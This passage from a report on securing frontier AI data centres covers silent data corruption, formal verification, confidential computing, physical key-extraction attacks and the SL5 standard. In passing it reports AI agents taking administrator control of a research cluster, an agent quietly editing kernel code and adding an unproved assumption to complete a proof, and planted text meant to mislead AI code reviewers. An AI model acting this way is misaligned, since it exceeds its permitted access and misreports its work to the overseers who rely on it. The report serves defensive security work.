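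Training runs also fail without an attacker. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3 to silent data corruption, in which faulty chips produce errors that go unflagged. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini team estimated that such corruption could affect training every one to two weeks.

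Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the training of two models with fewer than 140 million parameters. Errors in most parts of the models' forward calculations made the loss jump visibly, but the jump then faded. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage, so an operator who watched only the loss could have missed the most harmful errors.

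The researchers' remedy calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results, and it uses checks that need less computation for the rest of the model. On two larger models, with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, it kept training close to normal and increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. If the same held for a frontier model, a 100-day run would take about two to seven days longer. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a lighter method, in which software looks for suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

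An attacker could also target the power and cooling controllers. Malware has been used against industrial equipment before. Stuxnet sabotaged a nuclear programme, and Triton targeted industrial control systems. Many of the measures that protect server management should work here too, including a separate network, signed updates and two approvals for changes to safety limits. Physical cut-outs can protect the equipment even when an attacker controls the software.

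Users can also cause an outage by flooding a public model with requests that take unusually large amounts of computation. Usage limits on each account and spare capacity at the gateway reduce this risk.

### Telling sabotage from an accident, and recovering

A sudden rise in the loss could come from a defective chip, a programming mistake, bad data or an attacker. Altenbernd and colleagues found that silent corruption can also look like harmless numerical noise. An attack called Rowhammer changes bits in memory, much as a hardware fault would. Because hardware fails so often, engineers are likely to suspect a hardware fault first.

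Engineers can narrow down the cause by repeating the same training step from the same checkpoint on different machines. If the error disappears, the original machine was probably at fault, though malicious firmware could produce the same result as a broken chip. If the error returns, the cause is more likely to be in the code, data or checkpoint, and engineers can check the hashes to see whether anyone has changed those files since they were approved. Automatic recovery can hinder this investigation because it replaces the faulty machine and restarts the job before anyone has looked into the error. Keeping the machine's logs and a copy of its firmware would preserve the evidence.

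How to recover depends on whether the cause was an ordinary fault or tampering. After an ordinary fault, the operator can restart from the latest checkpoint or use a newer technique, dynamic replay, to recalculate only the lost part of the step. After tampering, the latest checkpoint may contain the attacker's changes, so the developer has to find one from before the intrusion, verify its signature and load it onto machines with clean firmware. Write-once copies at another site help because an intruder with administrator access may have altered everything on the main cluster.

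If an attacker poisoned the data, the developer can use provenance records to identify the checkpoints saved after the poisoned documents entered training, all of which are suspect. A developer that discovers the poison six weeks later may have to repeat six weeks of training on the entire cluster. Without reliable records, it might not know which checkpoint to trust and could have to restart the run from the beginning.

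## Can the chips and the software be proved secure?

Signature checks, access rules and limits on outgoing data protect a model only if the programs and chips that enforce them work correctly. Operators usually trust these components because nobody has recently reported a serious flaw in them. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the components can withstand an attacker who searches harder than anyone else has, and AI has made searching easier.

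To achieve high assurance, engineers first shrink the trusted core, the part of a system that has to work for its security to hold. They specify exactly what the core may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it meets the specification or have independent evaluators try to break the core. Programs outside the core may still have bugs, but those bugs can't defeat the rules the core enforces.

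Independent evaluation is a more common kind of evidence than formal proof. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require the encryption devices on links between sites to pass at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. But Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that the designers of FIPS 140-3 did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. Evaluators can report only on the attacks they tried, whereas a formal proof covers every input and every order of events that its model of the system allows.

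### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS trials

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and decides what each program is allowed to access. A microkernel does little else and leaves drivers and file systems to run as ordinary programs, which keeps it small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly.

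Its developers proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They used an intermediate version, more detailed than the specification but less detailed than the C. At each step, the proof shows that the more abstract version permits everything the more detailed one can do. So if the specification never lets a program write to another's memory without permission, the C code doesn't either. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and is written in Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

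The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors. The original proof took about 20 person-years according to Zhang and colleagues, and 22 according to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025). Few companies would put that much work into protecting fewer than 10,000 lines of code, especially when changes to the code require more proof.

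DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such software resists real attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles around seL4 and other verified components. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to reach the flight controls from there, but they were unable to do so.

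An AI data centre faces a similar problem when an intruder or a misbehaving agent already controls one machine. The HACMS result is encouraging, but six weeks is short compared with the years a state might spend on a top-priority operation.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They planned the overall argument, and AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs. The theorem applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers eight processor cores running at once and a power failure at any moment. It implies, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors.

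The table compares this project with seL4 and with CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language.

| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 12,500 lines | 100,000 lines | 6 person-years |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | 20 to 22 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |

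Even if both researchers worked full-time on the xv6 proof, it took them less than one person-year, about a twentieth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is loose because the theorems differ and the xv6 team could build on years of earlier research. Both researchers are also specialists, and they typed 6,058 prompts and often had to redesign the agents' work.

The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. Paying per token would probably have cost much more, since the agents read 174 billion tokens, though nearly all came from a cache. Either way, the AI cost far less than 20 years of expert salaries.

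AI also made the proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6's source code moves addresses throughout the machine code, which breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the proofs for new versions of the code 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours. That is fast enough for a developer that patches its systems every week.

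The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel. One bug meant that the processor could run instructions left over from a different program after a new one was loaded. Another had escaped testing because the emulator people used to run xv6 enabled by default a feature that the RISC-V specification leaves off.

Other experiments suggest that agents can now write difficult proofs reliably. The xv6 proof uses Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in Iris's core and had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild them. The model proved every one in about 380 hours, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries.

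The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers cut off its internet access and found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof assistant, though similar results existed in Iris's original language. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 seL4 theorems in an earlier test. Their own model, small enough to run on a company's own machines, proved 52% of a different set of 660.

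Kan and colleagues gave the model the statements to prove, and deciding what to prove is harder to automate. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test on systems code written in Rust, found that Claude models had high success rates but struggled to devise invariants, which are facts that stay true however long a program runs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem when their agents described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks. The agents could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them work with files and directories. A bug that one agent had not noticed kept it from proving a function correct, so the agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption.

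A proof checker accepts assumptions like that one, so the researchers used a tool to list every assumption behind the final theorem. Any developer buying AI-written proofs should repeat this check.

Verified software is also in commercial use. In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates the virtual machines that share a server (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). It runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which InfoQ (2026) described as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation. AWS says the proved properties include that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. Amazon's engineers designed the engine for verification from the start, and its models and proofs total about 330,000 lines. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the proof does not cover AI accelerators.

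Work on proving chips secure is at an earlier stage. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how AI agents, under Hickey's direction, designed a small processor and its software and submitted the chip for manufacture within five weeks. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean. The agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Separate tools, which Lean does not check, compared the proved design with the final circuit.

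The revised chip has about 11,000 logic cells, while large commercial processors have billions of transistors. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, presents the project as proof that the method can work, not as evidence that others would get the same result.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Nobody can yet prove a whole accelerator correct, so developers depend on a few security features built into it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes how these features should work together.

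An accelerator's root of trust holds a secret key that the manufacturer embeds in the chip. The host, which is the server the accelerator is attached to, can't read this key. When the accelerator starts, the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the next piece. Engineers call this secure boot. The accelerator also records a hash of everything it loads.

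For attestation, the accelerator signs those records with its embedded key and sends them to another machine, such as the one that holds the decryption key for the weights. That machine compares the records with a list of approved versions and releases the decryption key only if they match. A developer can therefore refuse to send its model to an accelerator that has outdated or altered firmware.

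Confidential computing then protects the weights while they are in use. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them in a part of its memory that it blocks the host from accessing. Before it restores the host's access, it encrypts everything that is about to leave. Accelerators working on the same model also check each other's identity and encrypt the data they exchange. An intruder who controls the host should see only encrypted data. This would stop the attacker in the compression study, who read the weights from a server they had taken over.

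AWS, Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell some of this technology, according to Gekker and colleagues, who also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for confidential computing to protect their models. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Manufacturers have no common format for attestation, and engineers need ways to monitor and repair a system whose memory they can't inspect. Most of the work so far has focused on answering requests rather than on training, although training handles equally sensitive data.

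The SL5 standard also identifies a weakness in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. They depend on the server's main processor (CPU) to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may also defeat the accelerator's. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the CPU by having the accelerator control its own memory. The standard would require the same of commercial chips.

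Current accelerators cannot stop a compromised host from combining approved operations to leak a model's weights. Firmware could check the order of operations, or developers could instead merge many small operations into a few larger programs, verify that none of these leaks data alone or in combination, and run nothing else. They could do this without the chip maker's help, though it may make their software more complex.

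Most of the other changes have to go into the chip's design before manufacture, so buyers must ask suppliers for them years in advance. Under the standard, the buyer would test a sample of the chips on arrival to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

Manufacturers design confidential computing to resist hostile software, but generally not attackers who can open the server. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that such an attacker could recover secret keys, including some used for attestation, with equipment costing less than $1,000. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and worked out the keys from patterns in that data.

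With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. A developer's key server would accept the report and release the key that decrypts the weights. Researchers showed that forged reports could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, because it relies on the CPU. *Battering RAM* (2025), by another team, describes an attack on an older type of memory using a device that costs about $50.

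Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with what they had promised, but it is a problem for developers who rent machines, because the operator's staff, or a government that can send people into the building, may have the physical access these attacks require. Confidential computing still helps against someone who breaks in over the network or controls the host remotely.

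The SL5 standard calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including its computing cores and memory. For example, the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Until such chips exist, an attestation report is reliable only if the developer knows who can physically reach the machine.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose hardware with a much smaller trusted core than today's confidential computing. Their "secure weight module" would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside one sealed, tamper-resistant unit. It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Requests would enter and answers would leave through a narrow interface enforced by the hardware.

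Companies already protect cryptographic keys with devices called hardware security modules, which sign or decrypt data on request but never release the key. A weight module would similarly protect a model by blocking any export of the weights and any operation not needed to answer a request. In the proposed design, the weights sit in memory that can be written only once. Fixed circuits carry them to the part of the chip that does the calculations and keep them out of the memory used for requests and answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else.

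Nobody has built a security module for model weights. Existing security modules contain fairly simple chips, while a weight module would need roughly the computing power of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues suggest that security should reduce the module's performance by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance that can withstand states will take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away.

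The module also needs an interface that limits how much its answers reveal about the model. It could return only the most likely tokens, withhold the model's reasoning or add random noise. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a module that holds cryptographic keys can safely perform. No comparable theory exists for language models, so someone could still train a copy on the module's answers.

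A module that only answers requests would not protect training, because training changes the weights at every step. A thief could take a checkpoint from the training cluster before anyone loaded it into a module. Developers would need to protect that cluster by other means, or design a second kind of module that can update weights without releasing them.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a system, and the real system may behave differently. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a commercial circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes didn't. The model's memory was also too orderly. The researchers corrected both problems and revised the affected proofs.

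The specification can also be wrong. At one stage the agents had proved that xv6's files survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it was worthless. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They discovered the problem only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

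Someone therefore has to read the final theorem closely. The definitions behind xv6's main theorem take up 4,627 lines, about two-thirds the length of the kernel, and rest on a processor model of another 21,000 lines. In Hickey's method, people write the requirements in plain language before any code exists, and agents check them for gaps and contradictions. Agents also restate each theorem more simply and prove that the restatement follows from the original, so it can be weaker than the original but not stronger.

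Side channels also limit what can be proved. A chip can reveal secrets through the time its operations take, the power it draws or the radio signals it gives off, and most specifications describe none of these. The xv6 theorem does not even rule out one program leaking data to another through the kernel. Amazon's proof does cover confidentiality, but any such proof applies only to the leakage routes included in its model. The SL5 standard would put the machines that handle protected weights in shielded racks, which cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

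Many proofs also show only that a system never does anything forbidden. The xv6 theorem, for example, would hold even for a kernel that printed nothing. This may be enough for a program that approves releases, since refusing every release is inconvenient but safe. But a shutdown system also needs a proof that the machines stop when someone gives the order.

A proof about a chip does not constrain the people who hold its signing keys. Someone could bribe the employees who approve firmware to sign a harmful version. The accelerator would then start it and attest, accurately, that it is running approved code. A manufacturer's employee could also alter the chip before it leaves the factory. The SL5 standard warns that this could bypass every other protection.

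Cryptography can fail even after experts have reviewed it. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert scrutiny. In July 2026, one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

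The review process caught the flaw before anyone had deployed HAWK. A similar flaw in a scheme already in use would be much more serious for an AI data centre, because secure boot, attestation and model release all depend on signatures. A verified program would still check each signature as specified, but an attacker could forge signatures that pass the check. Accelerators are especially exposed because manufacturers build the keys for checking firmware into the hardware. Developers should ask suppliers how they would replace a broken scheme in chips already installed.

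### Which parts are small enough to prove

Proof is still practical only for small programs. About 725,000 lines of the xv6 proof cover the kernel, roughly 109 for each line of kernel code. At that ratio, a program of one million lines would need more than 100 million lines of proof. The ratio may fall, since agents later translated the whole project into Lean at about half the length. But Linux and Kubernetes have millions of lines of code and change constantly.

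Judged by what people have verified so far, the parts of an AI data centre fall roughly into the following groups.

| Part | What a proof would show | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter on outgoing data | It never exceeds its set rate | Small enough now |
| Release gate | It never installs weights without two valid approvals | Small enough now |
| Boot and attestation firmware | It never starts unsigned code | Small enough now, if the manufacturer cooperates |
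| Core of the software that separates virtual machines | No machine can read or change another's data | Already in use on Graviton5 |
| Network settings | Only listed machines can connect | Feasible for a simple, stable layout |
| Job scheduler | It starts only approved jobs | Feasible if a small separate program makes the check |
| Accelerator | The host can't read protected memory | Feasible for some circuits, not the whole chip |
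| Operating system, drivers and training libraries | They have no exploitable flaws | Too large |
| The AI model | It never acts harmfully | Nobody can yet write the specification |

Gekker and colleagues suggest several of the same targets, including limits on outgoing data, network settings and the software that separates virtual machines. They add logging systems, where a proof could show that the record of events is complete and unaltered. They argue that a developer's internal systems may be easier to verify than a public cloud, because the developer controls the whole system and can inspect traffic that a cloud company would have to keep private.

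The large programs don't all have to be correct if a small verified one limits what they can do. The HACMS helicopter worked this way, with an unreliable part that could not reach the flight controls. In a data centre, the release gate and the limiter could run on separate machines that the scheduler's administrators can't change. When OpenAI's agents took over a Kubernetes cluster in July 2026, such a gate could have stopped them from releasing a model, as long as the two approval keys were stored out of their reach. It would not have kept them out of the cluster.

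## What would it take to withstand a state, and how close are developers to it?

A state that can't defeat a verified release gate can still recruit the people who approve releases, pick up signals through a wall or alter a chip on its way to the data centre. So protection at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, has to cover the building, the staff and the suppliers as well as the software. The most detailed public plan for this is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft (version 0.1) appeared in March 2026.

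Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies did the technical work, and a group of executives advised on strategy. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Developers helped shape the requirements, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of them.

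The Task Force designed the standard mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and her co-authors expect such a developer's best model to be worth more for internal use than as a product.

### An overlay on a government catalogue

The standard amends NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations usually choose. Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control allows unescorted access only to people with a clearance that the organisation chooses, and the standard fills in that blank with its own highest tier of vetting.

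Engineers call such a set of amendments an overlay. The Task Force chose this form because the catalogue has long been used and organisations that already follow it can easily adopt the additions. Readers can also see exactly what SL5 would change.

The first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design. A complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

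### Inside the facility

The protected network may connect several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, but it has no link to the internet or any other outside network. The weight enclaves are inside it and have a hard limit on outgoing data. Every machine on the network has to be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms where they handle their most sensitive material.

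Employees enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Filters on the power supply prevent outsiders from learning anything by measuring the current. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

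Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. Accelerators don't fit in such containers, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to an AI data centre.

Traffic from a weight enclave leaves the Red Zone only through hardened, alarmed conduits. Intelligence agencies require these only for unencrypted traffic, but the standard requires them for encrypted traffic too. Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". If one device has a flaw, the other should still protect the data.

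Developers would also keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and make subcontractors meet the same security requirements. Staff would use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards. These methods are more likely to reveal an extra component on a circuit board than a few altered transistors among the billions in a chip, so a developer would still depend heavily on the chip's manufacturer.

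The standard sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by how much access they give to protected models and critical systems.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
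| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for guarding weights, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a SenL-5 employee beside them the whole time.

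### What the Task Force doubts

Thiergart and her co-authors are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Their disclosure form is based on the US security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against records it may lawfully consult. A foreign intelligence service could send a recruit whose public record is clean, and the two-person rule only partly protects against such a recruit.

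Better vetting might require classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. The Task Force also hasn't settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it wants. The developer's own security chief would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules, and the Task Force asks whether this would give real assurance compared with government accreditation.

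Poisoned data is another weakness, since a developer has to keep bringing data, code and test questions into an otherwise isolated network. An attacker could plant text in code to mislead an AI model that reviews the code for flaws. The standard tells developers to invest in better detectors but acknowledges that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

They also doubt that long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. Weight enclaves may not use such links, but the rest of the protected network may, so an attacker who broke the encryption could steal algorithmic insights even if the weights stayed safe.

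Using two suppliers does not help if an attacker breaks an algorithm that both devices use. That danger has become more pressing. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

The draft has no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model inside the facility. Many of its defences against spies would hinder such a model too, and the Task Force expects later versions to address the threat more directly.

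### What only a government can supply

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks nobody is likely to build a data centre this secure without help from the US government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme coordinated by the White House. The Task Force also expects that developers may eventually need government help, but Nevo would give the government a much larger role from the start.

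| Need | A developer following the SL5 Standard | The government in Nevo's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secure site | Builds the site and certifies it | Owns the site and runs it with private partners |
| Staff vetting | Relies on a private form and lawful records | Designs the screening and may change employment law |
| Practice attacks | Tests its own defences on its own schedule | Attacks every three months, using undisclosed software flaws and physical intrusion |
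| Warning of real attacks | Studies its own alerts and outside threat reports | Gathers intelligence on threats to AI and shares it with cleared staff |
| Hardware | Assesses suppliers and inspects parts | Shares anti-tamper technology, maps supply chains and may stockpile parts |

Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The pilots could also shelter a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

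Developers can hire some of the expertise that governments have. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. A former intelligence officer knows how spies work but no longer has access to current classified reports or the legal power to investigate a suspect. Nevo's case is strongest for those two things and for practice attacks, where no commercial testing company can lawfully copy everything a state would do.

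Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat these companies' security as its own responsibility. The main drawback is that a developer's own government may also be a threat, as RAND warned. If the NSA and CIA attacked a developer's systems four times a year, they would learn how to get in. If the government owned the site, officials would also physically control the machines that hold the country's most capable models.

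### Why a standard certificate is not enough

Companies already buy certificates of good security, and most large data centres have several. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined whether the standards behind them suit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) covers SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO 27001 and several others. It identifies six main gaps:

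- **Traffic.** Ordinary standards assume that most threats cross the boundary of the data centre, where operators can inspect traffic. In a training cluster most data moves between accelerators, over networks that have no inspection points.
- **Management systems.** An intruder who controls job scheduling or server management can spread through an entire cluster.
- **Hardware.** Accelerators and their network equipment add a great deal of firmware that operators have to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
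- **Checkpoints.** Existing standards do not say enough about how to protect these copies of the model.
- **Detection and response.** Common monitoring tools may not keep up with so much traffic, and an operator who stops a cluster to contain an intruder loses expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** Outside classified sites, standards rarely ask for adequate protection against leaking radio signals.

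A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate without having protected what a state would most want. FAI still considers the existing standards a sound foundation and recommends adding overlays to them, as the Task Force did. Until a dedicated standard exists, it advises operators to give management networks their highest level of protection and to plan how to respond to incidents such as a stolen model or a poisoned checkpoint.

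FAI also found that the industry lacks shared terms for such incidents, which makes it harder for companies to compare what has happened to them. NIST's July 2026 draft has since addressed the computing side of AI data centres, though not their buildings, staff or suppliers. FAI looked only at training, and a data centre that also serves the public has more connections to defend.

### Where each developer stands

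In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most such efforts are still voluntary, so a company can usually weaken its promises without breaking the law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations now include protection at RAND's SL4, the first level meant to stop states. Anthropic's own models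 keep the ASL-3 protections that it introduced in 2025, mainly against non-state attackers.

Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might overtake it. Anthropic also cited RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Both arguments are reasonable, but when competition is intense, customers and governments can't rely much on a commitment that depends on what competitors do.

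Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in place of the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for outside review of these reports. Faisal writes that in the August report, Anthropic judged its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard.

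**OpenAI** promised less. Nevo wrote that its 2025 framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research cluster, which showed serious weaknesses in its defences against insiders. In October, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

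In its 2025 framework, **Google DeepMind** planned for only SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 should stop a skilled lone hacker but not a criminal group or an insider. Google's actual security may be better than this published minimum, and many people in the field regard the company as a leader in security, but Linwei Ding still took thousands of pages of its confidential files.

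The newest estimates come from security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers could do much more and the government should require them to.

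These ratings are informed opinions, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reviewers without that access could miss both strong defences and hidden flaws, so the objection is a good reason to be unsure whether either company is slightly above or below SL3. It barely weakens the main finding about states, because Anthropic says much the same in its own risk report.

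An earlier estimate was similar. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and said that some she did not name were much further behind. The two estimates used different methods, but together they give no sign that the leading companies moved up a level in 18 months. Even staying at SL3 may have taken a lot of work, because AI now lets a small criminal team do more with the same budget.

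No independent assessor with full access to a developer's systems is known to have published a rating on RAND's scale. On present evidence, developers' defences might stop many criminals, but no developer has shown that it could stop a capable state.

### The cost to research, hiring and dissent

At this level of security, the ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves and the quarantine for new data would both delay research, and nobody in a Red Zone could join a video call or look something up on the internet. Researchers could still run unreviewed experiments outside the enclaves, but the Task Force has not estimated how much research would slow overall.

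Thiergart warned in her talk that some government practices would not suit AI companies. US security clearances take too long, and a very large share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Strictly dividing information between teams, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. A developer that lost many of its best researchers this way might be more secure but no longer at the frontier.

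The public could also lose access to the strongest models. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model protected at SL5 could answer requests at all. The standard addresses this only for requests from inside the protected network, so a company might keep its strongest model for its own research and sell weaker ones.

Strict rules also make outside scrutiny harder. METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, but in a Red Zone they would need a constant escort who logged everything they did. Restrictions on former employees protect algorithmic insights, but they could discourage people from describing dangerous practices they had seen.

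Managers could also use the standard's insider-threat rules against employees who disagree with them. NIST's guidance on insider threats, which the standard adopts, says that some insider crimes come after a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. The standard lets a company suspend someone's access when it sees signs of risk, and a safety researcher who keeps objecting to a release could show the same signs as a disgruntled spy. NIST recommends involving lawyers to protect employees' rights and privacy, but the company still decides what counts as suspicious. Giving employees a way to raise concerns outside the security team would reduce the risk of misuse.

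### A switch within six months

Because of these drawbacks, the Task Force does not ask developers to adopt SL5 now. It wants them to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt it within six months of deciding to. They would have to build the rooms, order suitable chips and set up staff vetting years in advance, but researchers could keep their present way of working until the switch. Nevo also recommends preparing the tools without requiring anyone to use them immediately, and argues that this would not slow AI progress.

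However, six months is a long time in AI, about twice the lead that the best public closed models have over open-weight ones. If a developer decided to switch only after training a dangerous model, the model might spend half a year under weaker protection. The developer would therefore need to decide before it had the model, based on a forecast of what the model could do.

The switch also can't undo an earlier theft. An intruder in the old network might follow the developer into the new one through infected firmware or altered files. To move safely, the developer would have to start with clean machines and check every file it transferred, which could take much of the six months.

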